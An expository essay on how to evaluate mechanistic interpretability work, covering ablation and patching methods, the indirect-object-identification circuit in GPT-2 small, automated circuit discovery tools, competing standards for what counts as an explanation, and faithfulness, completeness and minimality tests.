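# From important components to explanations: how to judge interpretability methods

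## What a set of components tells you

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by studying its internal computations. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Developers choose how a model learns, but training sets its parameters, and nobody writes down what those parameters compute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that people's understanding of how models work lags behind what the models can do, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

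Much interpretability research identifies a set of components, such as attention heads or layers, that matter for a behaviour. The set locates the behaviour within the model, but explaining why the model behaves that way, or predicting what it will do on an untried input, requires further claims.

### A network as a graph

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. Each token position carries a vector, the residual stream, through the model, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with the keys of the current and earlier positions, and copies in the values from wherever the match is strongest. Researchers say the head "attends" to those positions. MLP (multi-layer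 perceptron) layers transform the information within a single position. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a learned feature or a connection. The model can be represented as a graph, with components as nodes and the flows of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph proposed as responsible for a particular behaviour. Because the residual stream sums everything the layers write into it, a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly, so the graph can have many edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) represents GPT-2 small at a level of detail that gives it about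 32,000 edges. Other researchers use finer or coarser graphs, and a circuit can only include what is in the graph they choose.

### Removing and swapping activations

To find out whether a component matters, researchers change its output during a run and watch what happens to the model's answer. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect as a difference:

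effect = m(x, with z = z₁) − m(x, with z set to z₂)

Here x is the input, m is a measure of the output, z is the component, z₁ is the value it normally takes on x, and z₂ is the replacement. Methods differ mostly in how they choose z₂.

Take the prompt "The capital city of France is", with the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" as the measure. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one head contributes +3 to this difference and the rest of the model +1, for a total of 4. Ablation replaces the head's output with an uninformative value, and there are three common choices:

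- Zero ablation sets the output to 0. The difference falls from 4 to 1, so the effect is 3.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. If that average contributes +0.5, the difference falls to 1.5 and the effect is 2.5.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other prompt, such as "The capital city of Italy is". If the head contributes −2 there, the difference falls to −1 and the effect is 5.

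So one head gets three importance scores, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which replacement value was used. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Replacing the output with its mean preserves that constant, but the head may never produce that value. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre, where there are no activations. Resampling always inserts a value that really occurs, but the score then depends on which other prompt the researcher picks.

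Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. Resample ablation does this in one direction, inserting a value from another input into a normal run. The other direction starts from the Italy prompt, where, say, the head contributes −2 and the rest −1, for a total of −3. Inserting the head's France value of +3 raises the total to +2, which recovers 5 of the 7 points that separate the two runs. Broadly, the first direction finds components that the behaviour needs, and the second finds components that partly restore it. Path patching is a narrower version that sends the swapped value only along chosen connections.

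My sums assume that the rest of the model behaves the same when one head changes, which is often false in real models. Patching also can't reveal what the two prompts have in common. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the France and Italy prompts can reveal which components distinguish Paris from Rome, but not which ones establish that the answer is a city. The list can therefore omit a component that the model needs.

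### One circuit, three versions

The standard worked case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Their measure was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name outranked the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (That is a lenient count. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a test bed, puts the model's accuracy at about 80%.)

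Their manual analysis ended with 26 attention heads. A head's name gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero. As a bare list, the result reads:

0.1, 0.10, 2.2, 3.0, 4.11, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.0, 9.6, 9.7, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.7, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9, 11.10

With role claims, statements of what each component computes, the same 26 heads fall into seven groups:

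| Group | Heads | Role claim |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repeated "John" by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is the subject) |
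| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are knocked out |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

An algorithm-level account describes how the roles combine. Wang and colleagues propose three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. The S-inhibition heads at the last token, "to", attend to the second "John", read that signal and write it into the queries of the name movers. Because of the altered queries, the name movers, which also act at "to", attend more to "Mary" than to either "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

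The information passed between the groups is mostly a location. When the researchers patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences where the two names had swapped places in the opening clause, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. Patching in outputs from sentences with random names in the original positions lowered the difference only to 2.45.

The bare list of components is enough for some purposes. An engineer can use it to decide where to intervene, and a reviewer can use it to check whether two methods found the same heads. It is also enough to compute a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues report 87% for their circuit, and that figure would be the same even if every entry in the role column were wrong.

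Claims about components' roles predict the results of single interventions. If the S-inhibition heads have the role given in the table, patching their contribution to the name movers' queries should send attention back to the first "John", and it did. But a list of heads does not determine their roles. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of this circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5, in which the S-inhibition heads directly suppress the logit of the subject's name. In the original analysis, they act one step earlier, on where the name movers attend, and only a few heads in the final layers have a large direct effect on the logits. Both descriptions fit the same four heads, but they lead to different predictions about those heads' influence once the name movers are removed.

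Some labels cover heads that behave differently, which a table can hide. Only four of the eight backup name movers closely resemble the regular ones, and one mainly writes "John". The researchers chose these eight because they were outside the other groups and had an effect above 2% after the knockout, a cut-off the researchers call arbitrary.

Only the algorithm-level account lets us predict what the model will do on inputs that differ from those studied. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they inserted an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. This is decent evidence for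 the account, but it also shows that the account is incomplete. With both names repeated, the three steps leave no name to output, yet the model still ranks the right one higher in about three quarters of cases. The researchers also concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

The account achieves its breadth by leaving things out. The three steps omit ten of the 26 heads, the backup and negative name movers. The backups also make it harder to identify which heads belong on the list. Knocking out all three regular name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so a search that relied on that ablation alone might have dismissed the heads that normally write the answer. The circuit contains only attention heads because the researchers intervened only on attention heads when they built it. When they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the logit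 difference dropped to −1.1, so MLP layers plainly do something for this task, but none of the three versions includes them.

### Where first, or what first

Most circuit studies begin with component identification (many papers call it localization), which means finding the components that matter for a behaviour, and then investigate what those components do. Sharkey and colleagues describe this order as identifying the roles of components, and contrast it with identifying components for given roles. In the reverse order, a researcher first writes down an algorithm with named variables, such as "position of the repeated name", and then searches the network for internal states that fill those roles. The usual check is an interchange intervention, a patch that tests whether a state fills the role of a named variable. A less demanding way to search is to train a small classifier, called a probe,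 to read the variable from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

The reverse order can only find what somebody has thought of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock. It did this with a method, based on Fourier transforms, that researchers understood only in retrospect. A team that had looked for carried digits would not have found this method.

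Starting with location has a different weakness. The researcher already has the components and wants an explanation for them, and several explanations usually fit. Sharkey and colleagues say that the field has regularly conflated hypotheses with conclusions, and that published papers rarely show the repeated guesses and failed tests that led to the final description. I worry more about this than about the blind spot of starting with an algorithm, because a search for the wrong algorithm can at least fail visibly.

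In practice, researchers mix the two orders. Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because it has an obvious algorithm, then worked backwards from the logits one group of components at a time. They located the name movers with path patching and ran experiments on those heads, which suggested a role. Based on that role, they next looked for whatever controls the name movers' queries. If they had waited for a complete list before asking what any component did, they would have had less to guide the search.

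### What the automated tools return

Conmy and colleagues divide the usual workflow into choosing a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, choosing the graph's level of detail, and running patching experiments to remove unnecessary parts. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), automates the patching. It works backwards from the output to the input. At each node, it replaces the value of one incoming edge at a time with that edge's value on a corrupted prompt, where the behaviour is absent. It then measures the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the pruned graph's predictions and the full model's. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, it removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from 0.20 to 0.22, but keeps the edge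 if the divergence would rise to 0.30. The remaining edges form a subgraph.

On a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits, including IOI, "without human intervention". That is generous, because for IOI, Conmy and colleagues show a recovered circuit whose heads all belong to the manual one, which is a weaker result than recovering every head. People also still choose the prompts, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the graph and the threshold, and these choices can decide the outcome. For example, on two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did badly with values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

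ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each edge, it multiplies the change in activation between the clean and the corrupted prompt by the gradient of the metric, which measures how steeply the metric responds to a small change in that edge. For example, if an edge's activation moves from 2 to 5 and the gradient is −0.4, the edge gets a score of −1.2. The method then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k, where the user chooses k.

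The scores are rough estimates of the true effects. On a code-documentation task, where the researchers could run the real patches for comparison, the estimates explained about a quarter of the variation in those effects (R² = 0.27). Yet the method matched the manually found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues call this surprising and suggest using the fast method first, then running ACDC on what remains. They also warn that agreement with a human-found circuit is an imperfect test, because those circuits contain errors and because none exists for a behaviour nobody has yet worked out.

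Both tools return a list of components and the connections between them, which narrow down what each component might be doing. If the graph treats each head's query, key and value inputs separately, an edge from 7.9 into the query of 9.9 is a strong hint that 7.9 affects where 9.9 attends. The edge doesn't show what information passes along it. Conmy and colleagues leave that question to the researcher, who forms and tests hypotheses about each node after the subgraph is found. Two years later, Sharkey and colleagues reviewed ACDC and its faster successors, and still listed describing the components' roles among the steps that these methods do not automate.

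## Decide what would count as an explanation

ACDC and edge attribution patching each return a subgraph. Critics complain that interpretability researchers too often call such a subgraph an explanation, but the critics do not all mean the same thing by "explanation", so work that satisfies one might not satisfy another. It is better to decide what would count as an explanation before running the search, when researchers have no result to defend.

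### The complaint about component lists

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a component, but several accounts of what the component does may fit the same drop in performance. The size of the drop also depends on how the rest of the system reacts. The paper gives an example from zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits downstream, so its effect overstates what the region itself does. In GPT-2 small, ablating the regular name movers understates their importance because the backup name movers compensate.

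In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) raise a similar worry about catalogues of learned features. They wonder whether counting and sorting a model's features differs much from naming every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

Even a successful edit may not show where the model produces a behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* reports that editing a single attention head changed the target behaviour as effectively as fine-tuning (further training) the entire model, which is about the strongest evidence for a location that an edit could give. But editing any one of several other heads worked just as well, so success at one head did not identify the location.

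### Lin and Liu's audit

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, tried to document how researchers justify their causal claims. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before a measured effect supports a causal claim. In a patching study, for example, the chosen components must cover every route by which the model produces the behaviour, the patch must not activate a route that is normally idle, and the metric must capture the property of interest. Lin and Liu argue that papers report a validation score, such as faithfulness, when they should state and defend such assumptions.

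One coder read ten papers from four families of methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score as causal support, three did so with caveats, and two, both studies of how the methods fail, kept the score and the assumptions separate. Two coders then rated 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They found a validation score used in place of identification assumptions in 19 papers when Lin and Liu settled disagreements strictly, and in 26 when they settled them leniently. On the strict count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders (a method for extracting learned features) did this, but only two of seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu think published warnings about misleading patches have made patching researchers more careful.

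The follow-up adds less than its size suggests because its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper lists its assumptions in the main text. The coders also agreed poorly on how much each paper disclosed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say that the audit does not estimate how common the problem is.

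They also treat the IOI study harshly. They code it as having no test that could have falsified its claims, yet Wang and colleagues used their account to predict which sentences would cause the model to make mistakes, and that prediction could have failed. Lin and Liu say that Wang and colleagues never considered parallel routes, although the backup name movers are one. They also describe the study as patching 10 heads, when its circuit has 26. Still, their distinction holds whatever the counts are, since the IOI circuit's faithfulness score does not depend on the claims about what role each head plays.

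### Sceptics and defenders

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a broader criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers. They doubt that a better analysis of the components would help much. A current model fills terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. Shorter explanations also leave out rare cases, where safety risks often arise.

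Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. DeepMind researchers needed months to find the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. A simple baseline detected harmful intent better than sparse autoencoders did. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons at once, and they cite successes in using such patterns to change what models do.

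The argument from size counts against explaining a whole model in a paragraph. It is weaker against an account of one behaviour, since the three IOI steps fit in a sentence and leave the rest of GPT-2 small unexplained. The point about rare cases is a stronger objection to such an account, because the IOI steps fail on sentences that repeat both names.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that the field is reductionist. Biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs and cells, and no level is more real than the others. On that view, a pattern across many neurons could be part of a mechanism, so some of this dispute is about which level to study. The rest is about what interpretability is for. Most of Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence for their alternative is evidence of control, and a person can control a system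 without knowing how it works.

One answer that defenders of component identification give to the narrower complaint is that identifying a set of components is already a causal claim, namely that ablating them changes the model's behaviour on the prompts studied. This claim is modest, but it could have been false. Some researchers claim no more than this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and the definition does not mention the components' roles.

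Another answer is that the set narrows the search. *Query Circuits* (2025) argues that a compact, faithful circuit allows more precise and efficient research. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise treat localization as one of several activities, alongside decomposing a behaviour into sub-functions and recomposing the system from its parts. But they define localization as assigning a sub-function to a part. By that definition, a tool that returns parts without their functions has not finished even the localization.

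Defenders can also point to later uses. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) grades research by how concrete and how well tested its recommended actions are. It describes early circuit studies as groundwork that recommended no specific action. Its examples of well-tested uses include methods for editing a model's knowledge that treat MLP layers as stores of keys and values. Those methods came from an idea about what MLP layers do, so this history supports exploratory work in general more than it supports component lists.

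Taken together, the answers justify doing component identification. They don't justify writing "explains" above a list of heads.

### Four standards for an explanation

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) observes that researchers rarely specify the goal of interpreting a model, so it is unclear what would count as a valid explanation. Researchers use at least four standards.

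Philosophers of science describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a behaviour. The IOI table of heads and roles lists the parts and activities, and the three-step account describes some of their organisation. Hu and colleagues use an experiment on mice to show what organisation adds. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and help restore the other, which a list of active regions would not show.

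To meet the mechanism standard, an explanation must also do more than match the model's outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The faithfulness scores in circuit papers measure behavioural faithfulness.

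Other researchers require an explanation to predict correctly what will happen when someone intervenes on a component, including where the effect will appear and which quantities will change or stay the same. This standard is easier to test than the mechanism standard, but an explanation can meet it without describing how the model's components are organised. For example, someone with a table of the effects of every possible ablation could predict each one perfectly without knowing how the model works.

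A third requirement is that an explanation help a person understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression. In their view, someone understands a set of observations when a shorter account lets them reconstruct the data or predict new cases. Being shorter is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. Whether an explanation meets this requirement depends on the reader. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to experts in the field where the model is used, and vice versa.

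Finally, an explanation may have to support a decision, such as whether to deploy a model or how to repair it. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when a paper label reading "phone" was stuck on it. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image does not show why CLIP relied on it. The researchers then found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written words, which made the error easy to explain and similar errors easy to expect. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a similar flaw in an airport weapons scanner.

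The CLIP finding does well on all four standards. Often they pull apart:

- A complete mechanism may be too long to understand. The three-step IOI account is easy to grasp partly because it leaves out ten of the 26 heads.
- An explanation can give a person a sense of understanding and be false. GPT-5's mistaken description of the S-inhibition heads is easier to follow than the original analysis.
- A good decision may need no mechanism. For someone choosing a filter for harmful requests, the simple baseline that beat sparse autoencoders is the better choice, even if nobody can say how the model represents harm.

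Williams and colleagues draw a pluralist conclusion from cases like these. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect the best division to vary with the purpose. This is sensible, but a researcher who picks the standard after seeing the results can always find one that the explanation meets.

### Choosing between explanations

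Two explanations may both meet the chosen standard. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with a case in which two teams published incompatible mechanisms for the same model. To help choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanatory virtues, properties they take as signs that an explanation is true. An explanation must first be valid, meaning it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a causal chain step by step and makes testable predictions. They then use the virtues to rank the valid explanations, giving most weight to fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary.

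Accuracy is the probability an explanation assigns to the data used to build it, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data collected later. The sentences in which Wang and colleagues repeated both names are a test of fruitfulness.

A researcher can measure an explanation's simplicity in at least three ways: by counting its entities, by measuring the length of its description in bits, or by finding the length of the shortest program that generates it. Counting treats a simple entity and a very complex one as equal, so "one MLP layer" looks simpler than "three attention heads" however complex the layer is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which measure is right for interpretability.

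An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it improves this score:

score = log P(data | E) − k(E)

Here k is a measure of complexity. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the three-step IOI account gives the observed answers a log-probability of −100 bits and takes 40 bits to write down, for a score of −140. Someone then adds a 15-bit clause about sentences where both names repeat. If the log-probability rises only to −90, the score falls to −145 and the clause is not worth adding. If it rises to −70, the score rises to −125, and the original account was too easy to improve.

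Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how strongly an account links observations to each other. Suppose an account gives each of two results a probability of 0.5. If it also gives the pair 0.5, because it implies that both occur or neither does, its co-explanation is log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. An account that treats the results as independent scores 0.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit analysis well on accuracy and falsifiability, moderately on simplicity and poorly on fruitfulness. They also mark it down on co-explanation, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and give no special credit when the explanations of two tasks share components. These ratings are judgements about how far a method attends to each virtue and are not based on experiments.

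The formulas are hard to apply, since circuit papers rarely assign probabilities to anything. Compact proofs come closest to a working version. A researcher turns the explanation into a program that reads the model's weights and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. Running the model on every input gives the tightest bound but takes the most computation. A good explanation lets the program skip work while keeping the bound tight, so researchers can measure the explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

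Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Preferring the simplest account of such a model would lead researchers away from the truth. It is safer to use the virtues to choose between accounts that have already passed intervention tests than to use them as a reason to skip those tests.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

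A researcher also has to check that the planned experiment can support the planned sentence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position* (a separate paper from Lin and Liu's), do this with a hierarchy from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference. It sorts causal questions by the evidence they need. Applied to IOI, it looks like this:

| Kind of claim | IOI example | Evidence needed |
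|---|---|---|
| Association: does A vary with B? | The logit of "Mary" tends to be higher when the name movers attend more to "Mary" | Activations and outputs from ordinary runs |
| Intervention: does changing A change B? | Inserting S-inhibition outputs from sentences with the names' positions swapped lowers the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99 | Patched runs on a stated set of prompts |
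| Counterfactual: for this input, would changing A have changed B? | On one sentence where the model preferred "John", it would have preferred "Mary" if the S-inhibition heads had signalled the right position | The same sentence, plus a way of setting the activations to "the right position" |

Evidence for a claim in one row does not establish a claim in a lower row. For instance, a successful probe supports only an association. Joshi and colleagues say that circuit discovery typically aims to show that a circuit is a key mediator of a behaviour. The usual evidence shows only that a particular ablation of the circuit changed the behaviour on the prompts tested.

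Joshi and colleagues also call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong when the researcher can specify the change numerically. A network's computation is repeatable, so one can rerun the network on the same sentence with the new values and check the result. A claim that describes the change by its meaning, as in the table's last row, is harder to verify, because someone must first show which activation values mean "the right position".

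The hierarchy does not separate relevance from role. "The S-inhibition heads suppress the logit of 'John'" and "the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention" are both claims about interventions. To tell them apart, the researcher needs an experiment for which they predict different results, such as ablating the S-inhibition heads while holding the name movers' attention fixed. Most of the ablation's effect should remain if the heads suppress "John" directly, and vanish if they work by redirecting attention.

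### What to write down first

All this suggests a first practical step, which costs an hour or so and no computing. Before the search begins, the researcher writes down:

- The behaviour and its measure. "GPT-2 small can do IOI" is too loose, because the model's success rate depends on how strictly one counts.
- The input distribution, including nearby inputs that the claim does not cover.
- The claim, in a form that could fail. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes stating every claim as nodes, edges, interventions and measured outcomes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) would add whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.
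- The audience and what they will do with the result. The checklist in *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, asks for a precise goal grounded in the intended use and the people it serves.

The entry for the S-inhibition heads might read as follows. In GPT-2 small, when a sentence contains two names and one occurs twice, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 carry the repeated name's position to the last token and change where the name movers attend. Inserting their outputs from sentences with the two positions swapped should make the average logit difference negative. If it stays near 3.5, the claim is wrong. The audience is researchers who want to know how a transformer handles repeated names. An engineer who wants a product to give fewer wrong names would need a further claim about which change to the model reduces errors without harming anything else.

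Lin and Liu would have papers add a section with a numbered list of assumptions. For each assumption, the section would include a test or a statement of what would count against it, and an account of how the conclusions change if it fails. Writing the list can expose a problem before review. For example, the assumption "The circuit covers every route to the answer" is plainly false for IOI, since the circuit leaves out the MLP layers. Lin and Liu admit that authors could fill in the section mechanically, so reviewers would have to check that the assumptions are substantive.

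The audience entry also determines which kind of evaluation the result needs. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) distinguish three kinds in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation with real users doing their own task, such as engineers repairing a deployed model. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's answer on a new sentence. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal score, such as faithfulness or the number of components, without involving people.

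The formal scores take little effort to compute and suit questions about the model itself, but they can't show that anyone understands the model better. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly where studies with people have already validated the type of explanation, or where such studies would be premature or unethical. To test a claim that an explanation helps people, Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much higher people's success rate is with the explanation than without it. If 70% of participants predict the model's answer correctly with a circuit diagram and 66% without one, the diagram's uplift is 4 percentage points, however faithful the circuit is.

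## Test whether the components reproduce the behaviour

The usual first test of a proposed circuit is its faithfulness score, which compares the circuit's behaviour with the full model's when the components outside the circuit are ablated. Wang and colleagues also asked that a circuit be complete, containing every component the model uses for the task, and minimal, containing no irrelevant ones.

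### Faithfulness

The IOI circuit scored 87% because its average logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56. A plain ratio like this credits the circuit with whatever score survives when every component is ablated. Researchers now often subtract that leftover score, m(∅), the score of the empty circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the circuit's score and m(M) is the full model's. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 1. The plain ratio is then 3/4, or 0.75, and normalised faithfulness is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or about 0.67. The empty circuit would get 0.25 on the plain ratio and 0 on normalised faithfulness.

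Normalised faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit that scored 4.6 in this example would get 1.2, so it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. This is easy to mistake for an excellent result, but it departs from the model's behaviour. When the full and empty scores are close together, the denominator is tiny and small changes in the scores can change the ratio a lot, so reporting the raw scores too is useful.

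Averaging over prompts can hide disagreements between the circuit and the model. Say the model's logit difference is 5 on one sentence and −1 on another, where it gives the wrong name the higher logit. The circuit's logit difference is 2 on both. Both averages are 2, so faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though the circuit succeeds on a sentence where the model fails.

### Completeness and minimality

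Wang and colleagues show why faithfulness is not enough by imagining a model with two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. But someone who thinks C₁ is the only circuit that produces the answer will expect the model to fail when C₁ is ablated, and it won't, because C₂ still works.

The completeness test looks for such hidden routes. The researcher picks a subset K of the circuit, removes it from both the circuit and the full model, and compares the results:

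incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference. The score should be small for every K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups such as all the name movers, produced no large scores. But a greedy search, which built up the most damaging set one head at a time, found sets with incompleteness scores as high as 3.09, compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them. They acknowledge that the circuit fails the hardest version of the test.

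They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers and a few others. It came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But removing random sets of heads or whole groups of them was enough to show that it was incomplete. A researcher who compared the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have chosen the less complete one.

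For minimality, each component v must make a difference after the removal of some other set K:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Removing K first accounts for redundancy. In the two-circuit example, removing part of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is working, so the researcher removes C₂ first. All 26 IOI heads passed, but the test was easy to pass because each head only had to change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, and the researchers could choose a different K for each head to bring out its effect. The test therefore rules out heads that do nothing, but it does not show that every head matters much when the rest of the circuit is intact.

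### How large a score is large enough

None of these definitions includes a threshold for passing. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal.

A hypothesis test starts from what one would expect if the circuit were not special. To test localisation, a researcher might find that ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 3, then ablate 99 random sets with the same number of components. If two of those sets lower it by 3 or more, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03, and the circuit's size alone is a poor explanation of the drop. Testing preservation needs more care, because failing to detect a difference between the circuit and the model proves little when there are few prompts.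 It is better to choose in advance the largest gap that would still count as equivalent, then test whether the true gap is smaller.

Random circuits are a useful comparison even without a formal test. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library from Lexsi Labs that includes this comparison. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, CircuitKIT's default method found a circuit with a perfect normalised faithfulness of 1.000 when everything outside it was patched with values from corrupted prompts. But the circuit's raw score was only 1.2 times that of a random circuit of the same size. In Llama-3.2 1B, another circuit with the same normalised faithfulness had a raw score 7.2 times that of its random counterpart.

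### The circuit track of MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods on the same tasks (IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions), using the same metric and taking replacement values from the same counterfactual prompts. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. A private test set includes names and objects that do not appear in the public IOI data, so a method can't do well just by fitting the public ones.

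Each method has to supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Plotting normalised faithfulness against size gives a curve, which the benchmark summarises in two numbers:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1. Zero is best.

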